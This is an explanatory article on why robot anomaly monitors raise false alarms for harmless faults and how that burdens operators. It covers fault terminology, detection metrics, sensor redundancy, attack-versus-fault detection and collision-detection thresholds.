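# False alarms from harmless faults in robot monitoring, and their effect on operators

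## Faults, anomalies, failures and alarms

A robot that works with little supervision usually has a monitor, a program that reads its sensor data, internal messages or movements and raises an alarm when they are abnormal. A human operator then has to decide whether to intervene. An alarm is false when no failure is present or coming. Measurement noise causes some false alarms, and real, unusual events that do the robot no harm cause others.

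Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, imagine a passing car splashing a robot that is mapping its surroundings with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The water makes the lidar's readings useless for a few seconds. If a monitor detected this and called the operator, the water would have run off by the time the operator looked, and the robot would be driving on unharmed. Spray also affects real sensors. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that a vehicle overtaking and cutting in closely can block a sensor completely, and that a spinning lidar shows a cloud of clutter 22 metres long behind a vehicle at 100 km/h.

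The alarm in this story was accurate about the lidar but useless to the operator. Describing this properly requires distinguishing between several words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

### From fault to failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define failure, error and fault for computing systems in general. A failure happens when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. They measure failure against what the system is for rather than its written specification, so a robot can meet its specification exactly and still fail. They accept that this makes some failures a matter of judgement.

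Fault, error and failure form a chain. A fault can lie dormant, like a bug in code that never runs. Once activated, it produces an error, which may spread through the system. If the error reaches the service the system delivers, the system fails. When that system is a component of a larger one, its failure counts as a fault in the larger system, and the chain starts again.

When a splash blinds a lidar, the splash is an external fault, and the lidar fails because it no longer delivers correct distances. For the robot, the blinded lidar is only a fault, and the bad points it adds to the map are an error. The robot fails only if it acts on those points in a way that spoils its task or does harm. The same alarm can therefore be true of the lidar and false of the robot, so anyone counting false alarms has to decide first which of the two the alarm should be judged against. For an operator, the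 relevant failure is normally the robot's.

Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is redundancy, whether deliberate or unplanned. For example, a self-driving car with cameras and radar can briefly do without its lidar. The second is that the system may happen not to use the corrupted part of its state, or may overwrite it before it causes a failure, as when the next clean lidar scan replaces the bad points.

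A non-malicious fault is one that nobody introduced in order to cause harm. The term covers wear, radiation, programming mistakes and bad decisions by well-meaning people, including people who lacked the competence for the job. Of the 31 combined fault classes in the taxonomy, 25 are non-malicious. The term describes only the intent behind a fault, not its consequences. A memory leak caused by an honest mistake can still end in complete failure. Gupta and colleagues sometimes write "non-malicious" where their argument depends on the fault being harmless. An alarm wastes the operator's time because the fault is harmless, not because it is non-malicious.

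### Three senses of "anomaly"

A monitor directly detects anomalies, not faults or failures. Gupta and colleagues found that the word "anomaly" is used in at least three senses.

A data point may be *extreme*, meaning above some threshold *t*, such as a motor current higher than the manufacturer allows. A point may be *isolated*, meaning that it is farther than *t* from all other points except at most *n* very close neighbours. If a gripper is otherwise always either low over a bin or high over a shelf, a height reading halfway between the two is isolated, but it is not extreme because it is close to the average. A point may also be *abnormal*, meaning inconsistent with a trusted model. The paper's example is an auditor who compares organisations by the ratio of tax to income. The auditor passes one very large organisation because its ratio is ordinary, even though its income and taxes are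 extreme. Similarly, a robot arm lifting a heavy load may draw an extreme current that is normal for that load.

In simple cases, transforming the data can remove these differences. Suitable rescaling turns an isolated point into an extreme one, and the large organisation no longer stands out if the ratio is tracked instead of the two raw figures. With dozens of sensors, nobody knows in advance which ratios to track, so the choice of meaning starts to determine which events set off the alarm.

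Any model of normal behaviour also rests on assumptions. Gupta and colleagues write the model as a function *F* that holds only under a set of assumptions *A*, and they criticise the monitors of the time for not checking *A*. If a robot built for flat floors drives onto a slope, much of its data will look abnormal under *F* because an assumption in *A* no longer holds.

Researchers in the wider literature also use "anomaly" in different ways. In their review, *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions*, Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found that some researchers use the word for a fault of unknown cause and others for the symptom of a fault. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues prefer to define it more broadly, as a deviation from expected behaviour, performance or state that *may* affect the mission. One of their examples is a robot with a learned motion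 planner that takes a path it has never taken before and arrives in about the usual time.

For studying alarms, it is most practical to define an anomaly more narrowly, as a departure from the behaviour or data that the monitor treats as normal. What counts as an anomaly then depends on the monitor. The new path is an anomaly to a monitor that compares routes, but not to one that checks arrival times.

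### Anomalies without failures, and failures without anomalies

Gupta (2018) wrote in slides with the same title as the paper, "Not all failures are anomalies, and certainly, not all anomalies are failures." A run can therefore have an anomaly, a failure, both or neither.

| | The robot fails | The robot does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomaly** | The robot drops its soldering iron | Benign anomaly: someone walks past in the background while the robot works |
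| **No anomaly** | A peg looks seated in its hole but is not | Nominal run: the robot does the job much as it did in its demonstrations |

Both examples in the top row come from *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026). The researchers recorded robots doing household and industrial tasks and labelled anomalies and failures separately. Their benign anomalies also include stray screws on the work surface and a fly landing on the table.

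How often an unusual scene leads to failure depends on what is unusual about it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, report simulated trials of π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It succeeded in 94.2% of runs in the original scenes, 79.6% with altered lighting, and only 15.8% with an altered camera. A monitor that flagged every altered scene would have been right each time that the scene was anomalous, but as warnings of failure, about four in five of its flags would have been false alarms under the new lighting, and about one in six with the altered camera. On a different benchmark, the same model succeeded in only 49% of runs in undisturbed scenes, so an ordinary-looking scene does not guarantee success.

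The bottom-left cell is the most dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm there. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied such cases in simulation with a two-armed robot. It took 500 episodes of each of two tasks, all of which the robot's own check had passed as successes, and compared them with the simulator's record of where the objects were. Of each 500, 238 were false successes when the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, and 159 were when it inserted a peg. A detector that used only the speeds of the arm joints found 97% of the false successes in the cube task and 65% in the peg task. A detector that used the final camera image found 94% of those in the peg task.

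Bedi himself warns against taking the joint figures at face value. They rest on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noiseless simulator can detect but sensor noise on a real robot would hide. Whether a failure "looks normal" therefore depends on the sensors the monitor reads. Monitors that use cameras also miss failures. The failure detector in *Guardian* (2025), which judges images with a vision-language model, caught 96% of the cases in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which it handled the right object and left it in the wrong state or place.

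An operator cannot judge how important a deviation is by its size. According to *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), outside disturbances such as a person knocking the robot's arm produce large changes in the signals, while a misaligned plug, which matters more to a factory, typically produces subtle ones.

### The four outcomes and how to count them

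At any moment the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, and a failure either is present or coming, or is not.

| | Failure present or coming | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Missed failure | Correct silence |

Avižienis and colleagues treat the two bad outcomes as failures of the monitor itself: it signals a loss of function that has not occurred, or it does not signal one that has. Aviation also separates false alerts from nuisance alerts. The US regulator, the FAA (2022), sets out a rule that lists "false and nuisance alerts" and says designers must prevent unnecessary alerts and give the crew a way to silence an alert caused by a breakdown in the alerting function. An alarm for the splashed lidar is an unnecessary alert, since nothing in the monitor has broken. Robotics researchers generally use "false alarm" for both kinds.

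Three ratios summarise how a monitor performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of target events that the monitor flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-target cases that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of alarms that point to a real failure. Machine learning papers often call sensitivity "recall" or the "true positive rate", and specificity the "true negative rate".

The word "target" in these definitions needs care. In an invented set of 200 runs, 15 have an anomaly that leads to failure, and the monitor raises an alarm in 14 of them. Another 45 runs contain a benign anomaly (40 with alarms), 5 fail without any anomaly (1 with an alarm) and 135 are nominal (5 with alarms), which makes 60 alarms in total.

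| | Target: anomalies | Target: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54 of 60 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Specificity | 134 of 140 (96%) | 135 of 180 (75%) |
| Share of alarms that point to the target | 54 of 60 (90%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

This monitor is very good at detecting anomalies. But three in four of its alarms need no action from the operator (right-hand column), and that share rises as failures become rarer. Of the 45 false alarms, 40 are correct detections of a benign anomaly.

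Rolland and colleagues measured the same effect on real recordings. They scored their detector against the anomaly labels, then relabelled the benign anomalies as normal and scored it again. On a soldering task, its specificity dropped by 23%, although the detector, its threshold and the recordings had not changed. A published specificity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels the researchers used. Rolland and colleagues also scored single video frames, whereas Bedi scored whole episodes, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

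### Gupta and colleagues' account of the problem

Gupta and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and a US Army vehicle research centre, listed harmless faults first among the open problems for robots. Their short discussion makes four claims and supports them mostly by argument.

One set of slides begins with the point that many anomalies are not failures, since a robot can behave oddly again and again without ever failing, but gives no count. A second set, from the Software Engineering Institute (2018), illustrates the point with an odd oil-temperature reading. Later work supports the distinction but doesn't establish how often harmless anomalies occur. *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark of robot-arm videos, states that an anomaly need not be a failure, nor a failure an anomaly. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) identifies harmless changes of scene as a weakness of detectors that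 react to unfamiliar data.

From this they infer that operators will receive many false alarms, which will overload them and lower their trust in the robot. They cite only one experiment for the loss of trust, published in 2009, in which people carried out military and robotics tasks together in a simulator. The claim is plausible, but one experiment is not enough to support it.

Their third claim concerns the usual remedy of thresholding the rate of alarms, so that an alarm stays on the operator's panel only if it recurs often enough. This removes many false alarms, but the choice of threshold is subjective, and a true alarm that sounds only once may also disappear. They knew of methods that adjust the threshold automatically but judged them brittle.

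Designers probably can't identify every harmless fault in advance, so they can't write a complete list of alarms to suppress. One proposal is to let the system learn from the alarms that operators dismiss. Some harmless faults can still be identified beforehand. For example, an engineer can often tell that movement in one corner of the camera image is irrelevant to the task, and the detector of Rolland and colleagues lets users mask such regions.

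The researchers also built a simple monitor for a Turtlebot 2, a cheap research robot. They used ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, through which the parts of a robot exchange messages. The monitor recorded only how many messages arrived on each channel, when they arrived, and how often one type followed another. The researchers then sent the robot along set paths and injected random mixtures of jerky turns, controller disconnections, changes of speed and departures from the sensible route. The monitor detected the anomalies 70% of the time.

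The 70% figure measures sensitivity to anomalies. The paper does not report how many of the injected anomalies were failures, how many runs there were, or how often the monitor raised an alarm when nobody had injected an anomaly. Neither set of slides gives a false-alarm rate either. Without one, the 70% does not show that the monitor worked, because an alarm that sounded at random in 70% of all runs would have scored the same. The test did achieve its purpose, which was to expose the limits of ROS 2. When one program recorded every message to disk, the system hung and lost messages, which would disturb the message counts that such a monitor depends on.

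## How a robot can behave abnormally without failing

A Turtlebot that turns jerkily or leaves the sensible route, as Gupta and colleagues made theirs do, may still reach its destination. When it does, something has kept the fault from causing a failure, and the point where this happens determines what information a monitor would need to avoid a false alarm. A second sensor would be enough in some cases, but in others the monitor would need information about how long a disturbance will last or what the operator intended.

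### Redundancy and feedback

Many robots can measure the same quantity in more than one way. A wheeled robot, for example, can work out its speed from a GPS receiver and from wheel encoders, which count the turns of each wheel. If one wheel slips on snow, its encoder reports too high a speed, and a monitor that reads only that encoder detects a clear anomaly. The robot can still get its true speed from the other sensors.

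*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) uses an established way of combining such readings. The program turns each reading into an interval, the measured value plus or minus an error bound for that sensor. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are wrong at any moment, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The program therefore keeps the smallest interval that contains every point lying in at least that many.

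Suppose that three sensors, each with an error bound of 0.2 m/s, report a robot's speed as 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9 m/s, and that at most one of them is wrong. The third is an encoder on a slipping wheel. The ranges allowed by the first two readings overlap between 0.9 and 1.2 m/s, and the third range overlaps neither. The robot uses the overlap as its combined estimate, so the slipping wheel has no effect on it. The encoder has failed for a moment, but the robot has not, because no error reaches the part of the program that controls its speed.

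This protection has limits. Park and colleagues tried the method on the LandShark, an electric ground vehicle with a GPS unit and an encoder on each side. In one of their settings, they looked for the worst stretch of 50 readings, or five seconds of driving. The combined interval missed the true speed in 9 of the 50 readings when the program allowed for no wrong sensors, and in 3 when it allowed for one. Allowing for a wrong sensor also made the estimate less precise, as the average width of the correct intervals grew from 0.33 to 0.39 m/s.

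Feedback control can compensate for a disturbance without a second sensor. A robot arm's controller compares each joint's actual position with its intended position and adjusts the motor current until they match. When cold stiffens the grease in a joint, the controller supplies more current and the arm still follows its usual path. Monitoring therefore detects an anomaly in the motor current but not in the arm's path. The arm lags behind only if the motor reaches its maximum current.

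Feedback can also hide a fault that is getting worse. If a failing bearing causes the friction, the extra current that compensates for it is an early sign of a breakdown. The robot may work correctly today and break down next month, so anyone who labels alarms as false has to decide how soon a failure must follow an alarm for the alarm to count as true.

### Faults that end in time

A GPS receiver in a tunnel loses its satellite signals and gives wrong positions or none at all. When the vehicle comes out, the readings are right again. Park and colleagues call this a transient fault, meaning that a sensor gives wrong measurements for a short time and then recovers on its own. They regard such faults as a normal part of a sensor's operation. Tall buildings can have the same effect, and an overloaded network can deliver measurements so late that they are no longer accurate.

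In these cases, an error may well enter the robot's estimate of its position or speed, but good readings replace the bad ones before the robot has acted on the error long enough to do harm.

Park and colleagues describe transient faults as "benign", but whether they are depends on the robot as well as the sensor. A car can cross a short tunnel by adding up its own movements from its last known position. Small errors accumulate, though, and in a long tunnel they may put it in the wrong lane. A fast robot has less time to recover from a fault. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a delivery drone flying at high speed may be unable to avoid an obstacle it misses in even one image.

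A fault that will last ten seconds looks the same at the tunnel entrance as one that will last an hour. The monitor can spare the operator an alarm about the short fault only by waiting for it to clear, which also delays the alarm about the long one.

### Sound sensors and invalid data

Sometimes the sensor has no fault. A lidar pointed at open sky receives no echo, so it has no distance to report. The lidar is working as its maker intended, but a mapping program that requires a number for every beam cannot use the result.

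Gupta and colleagues divide the path of the data into the sensor, the processing that cleans its output, and the interpretation that gives the output meaning for the robot. A sensor can work perfectly and still produce data that are invalid for the later stages. Gupta and colleagues describe two views of this. On the first, only the interpretation of data can be anomalous, so a monitor should watch the interpretation stage. They compare this to a person who believes they have seen a UFO because their brain misinterpreted real light. On the second, engineers may set limits on what counts as normal data, and the processing stage should catch whatever falls outside them. They find the second view arguably more practical, and also recommend that robots filter out invalid data without raising an alarm about abnormal behaviour.

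When a beam points at open sky and returns no echo, the mapping software determines whether this causes a failure. If the program discards the beam, the missing echo is harmless. If it reads the missing distance as zero, it places an obstacle directly in front of the robot, and the robot stops. A monitor that checks only the raw data cannot distinguish these cases, because the reading is the same in both.

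Moving the monitor after the filter would remove many of these false alarms, but the monitor could then miss some failures. If the filter discards every beam for a minute, the robot has no view of its surroundings, yet nothing in the filtered data is abnormal. It therefore makes sense to keep counting how much data the filter discards.

### Changes in the surroundings

A robot in good working order can also behave abnormally when its surroundings change. When Gupta and colleagues' flat-floor robot drives onto a slope, its body tilts and its motors work harder. They argue that a monitor should detect this, and that checking whether the floor is still flat is sometimes more effective than watching for odd behaviour. That is good advice for finding anomalies, but not every slope is a reason to call an operator, since the robot may have plenty of power for a gentle one.

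On such a slope, the change causes no error because the robot can work in conditions beyond those in which its normal behaviour was recorded. A new object in view often causes no error either. Sinha and colleagues note that clothing styles and typical pots and pans vary between households, so every home differs from the laboratory where engineers trained a household robot. A monitor that reported every unfamiliar object would be correct each time, but the constant reports would soon become unbearable.

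The same kind of change can be harmless at one intensity and harmful at another. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that had learned to pick up a cube under normal lighting by running it under red light at five intensities. The program failed under the two strongest lights and succeeded under the three weaker ones. If a monitor had flagged every red light, three of its five alarms would have been false. The paper lists only one run for each intensity, so the results don't show precisely how strong the light must be to cause failure.

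### Driving a robot hard on purpose

Operators sometimes deliberately take a robot beyond its normal range. Gupta and colleagues mention an operator who pushes a robot to the edge of its limits in an emergency, which they point out can be entirely rational.

They describe the situation with nested sets. *OE* is the set of all possible operating conditions, with one dimension for each attribute, such as load or speed. *N* is the set of normal conditions. *FOS* is the larger set of conditions the robot can withstand because its designers built in a factor of safety, so *N* ⊆ *FOS* ⊆ *OE*. If an arm normally lifts up to 10 kg but can safely bear 15 kg, a 12 kg load puts it outside *N* but inside *FOS*. The chain stops at its first step, because the extra load strains the arm without damaging it or putting any part of it into a wrong state. An alarm would give the operator no new information,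 because the operator chose the load.

This judgement also depends on how long the behaviour lasts. Gupta and colleagues compare it to redlining a car, which means running the engine at the top of its speed range. Doing this briefly isn't necessarily anomalous, but the longer it goes on, the more likely something is wrong. They propose a risk model that gives each state a degree of risk as it moves away from the safety margin. A monitor would add up how long or how often the robot stays in risky states and trigger an emergency stop only when the total became too high.

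They did not test the proposal, and they admit that most of the risk surface is unknown, since nobody has tried most combinations of load, speed and posture. A program would have to learn or infer the rest. The safety margin may also shrink with age. An arm that could bear 15 kg when new may not do so after years of wear, and a monitor that still used the original figure would treat a dangerous load as harmless.

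### Out-of-distribution input

Many robots now rely on models trained on examples, and these models add another kind of anomaly. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the model's training data. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed, precise definition of the term, and they describe two ways of thinking about it.

The first compares whole bodies of data. The training examples come from a distribution *P*<sub>train</sub> over inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, and the examples the robot meets in use come from a distribution *P*<sub>test</sub>. Any difference between the two is a distributional shift. In a *covariate shift*, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, when a drone whose vision model learned from daytime images flies at night, the images are darker but the correct label for a tree is the same. In a *label shift*, *p*(*y*)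 changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. The relation between inputs and answers can also change, for instance when worn actuators make the drone respond differently to the same command.

The second way of thinking concerns which inputs a particular model can be trusted on. Sinha and colleagues call doubt about this *functional uncertainty*. It can arise without a shift in the data. Even if *P*<sub>test</sub> and *P*<sub>train</sub> are identical, the model may do badly on a rare input because it saw too few examples of it.

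Ordinary operation can also look like a shift in the data. Engineers typically shuffle together training images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a car on a single trip probably meets only one kind. A monitor that compared the last half hour of driving with the whole training set could therefore detect a clear difference whenever it rained.

Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole system, not just its learned model. They illustrate this with a delivery drone whose vision model has never seen certain objects. A collision is unlikely if the drone misses an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, but much more likely if it misses a nearby tree. Both objects may be equally strange to the model, so a measure of strangeness cannot separate them. The drone may tolerate occasional errors, but flying at night degrades its vision in image after image,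 so it is useful to know how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure.

They also observe that reliability requirements make failures of a whole system extremely rare, even when its learned components often make mistakes. If so, a monitor that raises an alarm at every component error will produce almost nothing but false alarms, however accurately it detects those errors.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments. It leaves open how a monitor could judge consequences, which later researchers built filters to do. Judging them is difficult partly because it requires information about distance and speed, which may also be wrong in strange conditions. For example, a drone that mistakes a tree for a distant bird will classify the object as harmless.

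Detecting novelty can help a robot even when it doesn't help an operator. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a household robot could decline to handle an object unlike any in its training data, which is better than dropping it. But a robot must still do something after its monitor raises an alarm, and that response can be dangerous. A drone that responds by landing, for example, must not land on a busy road. If the alarm is false, the response can put the robot in more danger than the anomaly did.

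### Using novelty to predict failure

Sagar and colleagues mainly studied RoboMD, a program that searches for scene changes that cause failures in a robot's policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements. In an appendix, they tried to measure how well image-based detectors recognise failures by testing two small networks, a simple convolutional network (CNN) and a slimmed-down ResNet-18, on images from successful and failed runs of three tasks.

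| Task | CNN: failures flagged | CNN: successes flagged | ResNet: failures flagged | ResNet: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 39% | 26% | 60% | 66% |
| Can | 7% | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| Lift | 8% | 13% | 47% | 49% |

In five of the six comparisons, the network flagged a larger share of the successes than of the failures. A random alarm would have flagged both at the same rate. If failures had been as common as successes, only 38% of the CNN's alarms on the lifting task would have been for failures. The share would be even lower in a working robot, where failures are rarer.

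Sagar and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detectors alone lack the sensitivity and specificity needed to detect failures, but their results are weaker evidence for this than they suggest. An out-of-distribution detector normally models its training data and measures how far each new input lies from it. The networks described in the paper's appendix end in a layer that sorts images into two classes, so they appear to be ordinary classifiers. When ranking pairs of one success and one failure, they scored between 44% and 57% on the three tasks, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test shows that these small networks could not recognise the failures from images of 84 by 84 pixels, but it is weak evidence of how a well-built novelty detector would have done.

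In the same paper, policies with different designs failed under different changes of scene, so the same unfamiliar table or light could be harmless to one robot but not to another. After Sagar and colleagues retrained a lifting policy on failures that RoboMD had found, its accuracy rose from 68% to 93%. A monitor that still compared each scene with the original training data would flag the same scenes as before the retraining, but more of its alarms would be false because the robot could now handle more of those scenes.

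### When a harmless fault looks like an attack

Some monitors are built to detect attacks, such as fake satellite signals that lead a vehicle off course. A GPS receiver that behaves abnormally in a tunnel causes a false alarm in these monitors, and people may respond to that alarm much more drastically than to an ordinary fault report.

Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, describe how staff respond differently to faults and attacks in industrial control systems, the networks of sensors, computers and valves that run water works and power grids. When staff suspect a fault, they usually keep the process running and arrange maintenance. If the fault is serious, they fit spare parts or switch to a backup line. When they believe the plant has been attacked, they may shut it down for hours, so mistaking a fault for an attack can cause a needless shutdown. The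 opposite mistake is also harmful, because staff will underestimate the attack.

Most detectors cannot distinguish an attack from a fault, since they register only the effect on the process. Ahmed and colleagues show pressure readings from a water-distribution test plant during an attack that caused a leak and during a fault that resembled one. A statistical detector cannot separate the two. They also interviewed 19 people, including researchers at test plants, security experts, and engineers from steel and water plants. Eighteen said either that they had adopted no measure for telling attacks from faults, or that they had never come across a method that was even nearly robust. This is an opinion paper with a small sample, and the figure of eighteen combines people who knew of no good method with people who had not adopted one.

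*Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) had earlier offered robots a partial solution, based on the fact that sensors often go wrong briefly but seldom for long. It gives each sensor a *transient-fault model* with three numbers: an error bound *ε*, a window length *w*, and the maximum number *e* of faulty readings allowed in any *w* successive readings. A reading is faulty if it differs from the true value by more than *ε*. If a sensor produces more than *e* faulty readings in a window, the method treats it as attacked.

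The monitor has no access to the true value, so it compares the sensors in pairs. If the readings of sensors *i* and *j* differ by more than *ε<sub>i</sub>* + *ε<sub>j</sub>*, their intervals do not overlap, and at least one reading must be faulty. One such disagreement could easily come from a transient fault. If there are more than *e<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>j</sub>* disagreements within the shorter of the two windows, they cannot all come from transient faults, and the monitor raises an alarm.

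Park and colleagues chose the numbers from four minutes of driving the LandShark at a steady 1 m/s over grass, asphalt and snow. For each window length, they plotted the largest share of faulty readings against the error bound. As the bound gets tighter, this share rises slowly at first because only real faults exceed the bound, then steeply once ordinary noise exceeds it too. They set the bound where the curve bends.

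For a window of 50 readings, or five seconds, the GPS had a bound of 0.19 m/s and an allowance of 9 faulty readings, and the left encoder had a bound of 0.195 m/s and an allowance of 11. The monitor therefore raises an alarm about this pair when their speeds differ by more than 0.385 m/s in at least 21 of the 50 readings. A wheel can spin for one second without triggering the alarm, though three seconds of spinning can trigger it.

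The researchers then recorded 17 runs of about 50 seconds each and added false values to the recording of one sensor at a time. They compared their method with an existing detector that flags any sensor whose interval lies entirely outside the combined interval.

| Detector | Tests with a false alarm | Detection of a constant error of 0.8 m/s | Detection of a random error of up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
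| Existing detector | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% |
| Window of 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% |
| Window of 50 readings | 0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Window of 200 readings | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With the shortest window, the new method raised about ten times as many false alarms as the existing detector it was meant to improve on, because a half-second slip can fill half of a ten-reading window. The existing detector kept its false alarms low by using very wide error bounds, so it missed more than a third of the constant errors. Longer windows improved both figures. Park and colleagues report that the longer windows delayed detection only slightly, although a monitor with a 200-reading window cannot make its first test until 20 seconds after the start.

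The zeros are encouraging, but they come from about 14 minutes of driving. Park and colleagues prove that their method never raises a false alarm if the fault models are correct, so the models for the ten-reading window must have been wrong, and four minutes of training data had not captured the sensors' worst behavior. The models are harder to get right for a robot that works in varied ways. *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2016) addresses systems with several operating modes, for which the original method has only one fixed set of numbers.

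A larger limitation is that the method distinguishes short faults from lasting ones but counts every lasting fault as an attack. An encoder with a bent mounting would set off the same alarm as an intruder. The robot should stop trusting the sensor in either case, but the operator needs to know the cause, because a bent mounting calls for a spare part and an intruder calls for a security investigation. Ahmed and colleagues object that the method copes with transient faults but not with permanent ones, and that it needs several sensors to measure the same quantity.

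To identify the responsible sensor, the monitor also needs a limit on how many sensors can be under attack. Suppose that at most *a* of the *n* sensors are. If one sensor persistently disagrees with more than *a* others, it must be under attack, since otherwise all of those others would be. This works only if *a* is smaller than *n* − 1. With the LandShark's three sensors, the monitor can identify a single attacked sensor because it disagrees with both of the others. If two might be under attack, the sensor that disagrees with both could be the only one not under attack. Ahmed and colleagues state more generally that redundant sensors can help to isolate faults and attacks, provided that the attacker has not reached all of them at once.

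They suggest several other clues, none of which they tested. They suppose that faults are abrupt and brief, while attackers work slowly to do substantial damage. This rule would misclassify wear, which is gradual but harmless. They also expect a fault to strike one device at random and an attack to change several devices together. However, an attacker may imitate a fault, so no clue from the readings alone is conclusive. Their proposal to examine network traffic alongside the process data is more promising, because a leaking pipe and a falsified pressure reading may produce the same curve, but only the falsified reading requires somebody to interfere with the messages.

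## Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor needs at least one setting like those Park and colleagues chose for the LandShark's sensors. Readings never match the expected values exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference must be, or how long it must last, before it sets off an alarm. That decision largely determines how many false alarms the operator gets and how many failures the monitor misses.

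### From prediction to residual

A robot arm that works beside people should stop when it hits one of them. Few arms have touch-sensitive skin, so the program usually has to infer a collision from motor and joint readings. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) compares several ways of doing this.

The simplest model-based method calculates the torque (turning force) each motor should need for the planned movement and compares it with the torque the motor applies. The difference is the *residual*. If the elbow motor should need 20 newton-metres (Nm) but applies 26, the residual is 6 Nm, and the arm may be pushing against a person.

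This works only while the arm follows its plan closely. Using the arm's real motion instead requires its acceleration, which most arms do not measure, and calculating acceleration from joint positions amplifies the noise. Haddadin and colleagues therefore prefer to track the arm's momentum, which they calculate from joint positions and speeds. The program predicts how the momentum should change under the motor torques, gravity and the arm's own motion, and attributes any other change to an outside force. With a perfect model and no noise, the residual *r* of each joint obeys

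*dr*/*dt* = *K*(*τ*<sub>ext</sub> − *r*)

where *τ*<sub>ext</sub> is the torque caused by outside contact and *K* is a gain that the engineer chooses. While the arm moves freely, *r* is zero. When something pushes on the arm, *r* climbs towards *τ*<sub>ext</sub>, covering 63% of the distance in a time of 1/*K*. If *K* is 25 per second and a steady push adds 10 Nm, the residual reaches 6.3 Nm after 40 milliseconds.

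The residual on a real arm is never quite zero because the current and position sensors are noisy, the model of the arm's mass is slightly wrong, and friction varies with load, temperature and time. An arm that picks up a heavier tool than its program is set for will show a lasting residual even though nothing has touched it. The program therefore raises an alarm only when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

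A smaller gain *K* smooths out noise, which allows a lower threshold, but it also slows the residual's response. In a noiseless simulation of an arm striking a human head, Haddadin and colleagues found that *K* had to be at least 500 per second for an almost immediate response. On their real arms, noise and delays limited it to between 25 and 75. When they drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s, the contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the estimated torque started to rise noticeably only about 5 milliseconds after the contact force did. In a hard impact like this one, detection mostly affects what the arm does after the impact.

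### A fixed limit

To choose a fixed threshold, Haddadin and colleagues suggest running the arm through a suitable set of movements without any contact, recording the largest residual *r*<sub>max</sub> at each joint, and adding a small safety margin:

alarm if |*r*| > *r*<sub>max</sub> + margin

Basing the threshold on the largest residual from the test movements prevents most false alarms, but it can miss light contacts and detect soft ones late. If friction peaks during one fast swing, the residual must be just as large to trigger the alarm when the arm is moving slowly beside someone's hand.

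A longer test also tends to produce a larger maximum. If all runs are done under the same conditions, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the highest score so far. The margin is meant to keep such scores from triggering alarms, but the rule doesn't specify how large it should be. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold by ranking the scores of past runs.

In one experiment, Haddadin and colleagues set each limit at 5% of the joint's maximum torque, which is 9 Nm at the two joints nearest the base and 1.75 Nm at the last three. When a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, the monitor detected the contact and the arm stopped in about 200 milliseconds. The researchers report no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace with these limits, but they do not say how many hours of movement that covers.

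They also describe a way to detect fast impacts without lowering the limit on the whole signal. Errors in the model change slowly as the arm moves, whereas a hard collision changes the torque abruptly. A high-pass filter removes the slow part of the residual, so a lower limit can apply to the rest. The filter also removes the signal from slow pushes, such as when the arm gradually squeezes a person against a wall, so the program needs a second, slower check for those.

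### Requiring several crossings

When the noise has a known distribution, an engineer can calculate a limit's false-alarm rate in advance. Suppose the residual of a healthy robot follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, and the monitor raises an alarm when the residual rises above 3*σ*. The probability of a false alarm at any one check is *p* = 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. A monitor that checks 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so noise alone pushes the residual above the limit at about 49 of them.

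Raising the limit would reduce the crossings, but so would requiring several in a row. This is a *persistence rule*:

alarm if *r* > 3*σ* at *n* successive checks

If the noise is independent between checks, the chance that three given readings all exceed the limit is *p*<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.5 in a billion. At 36,000 checks an hour, this happens about once in 11,000 hours, or 15 months of continuous operation. A limit on single readings would have to rise to about 5.85*σ* to achieve the same rate.

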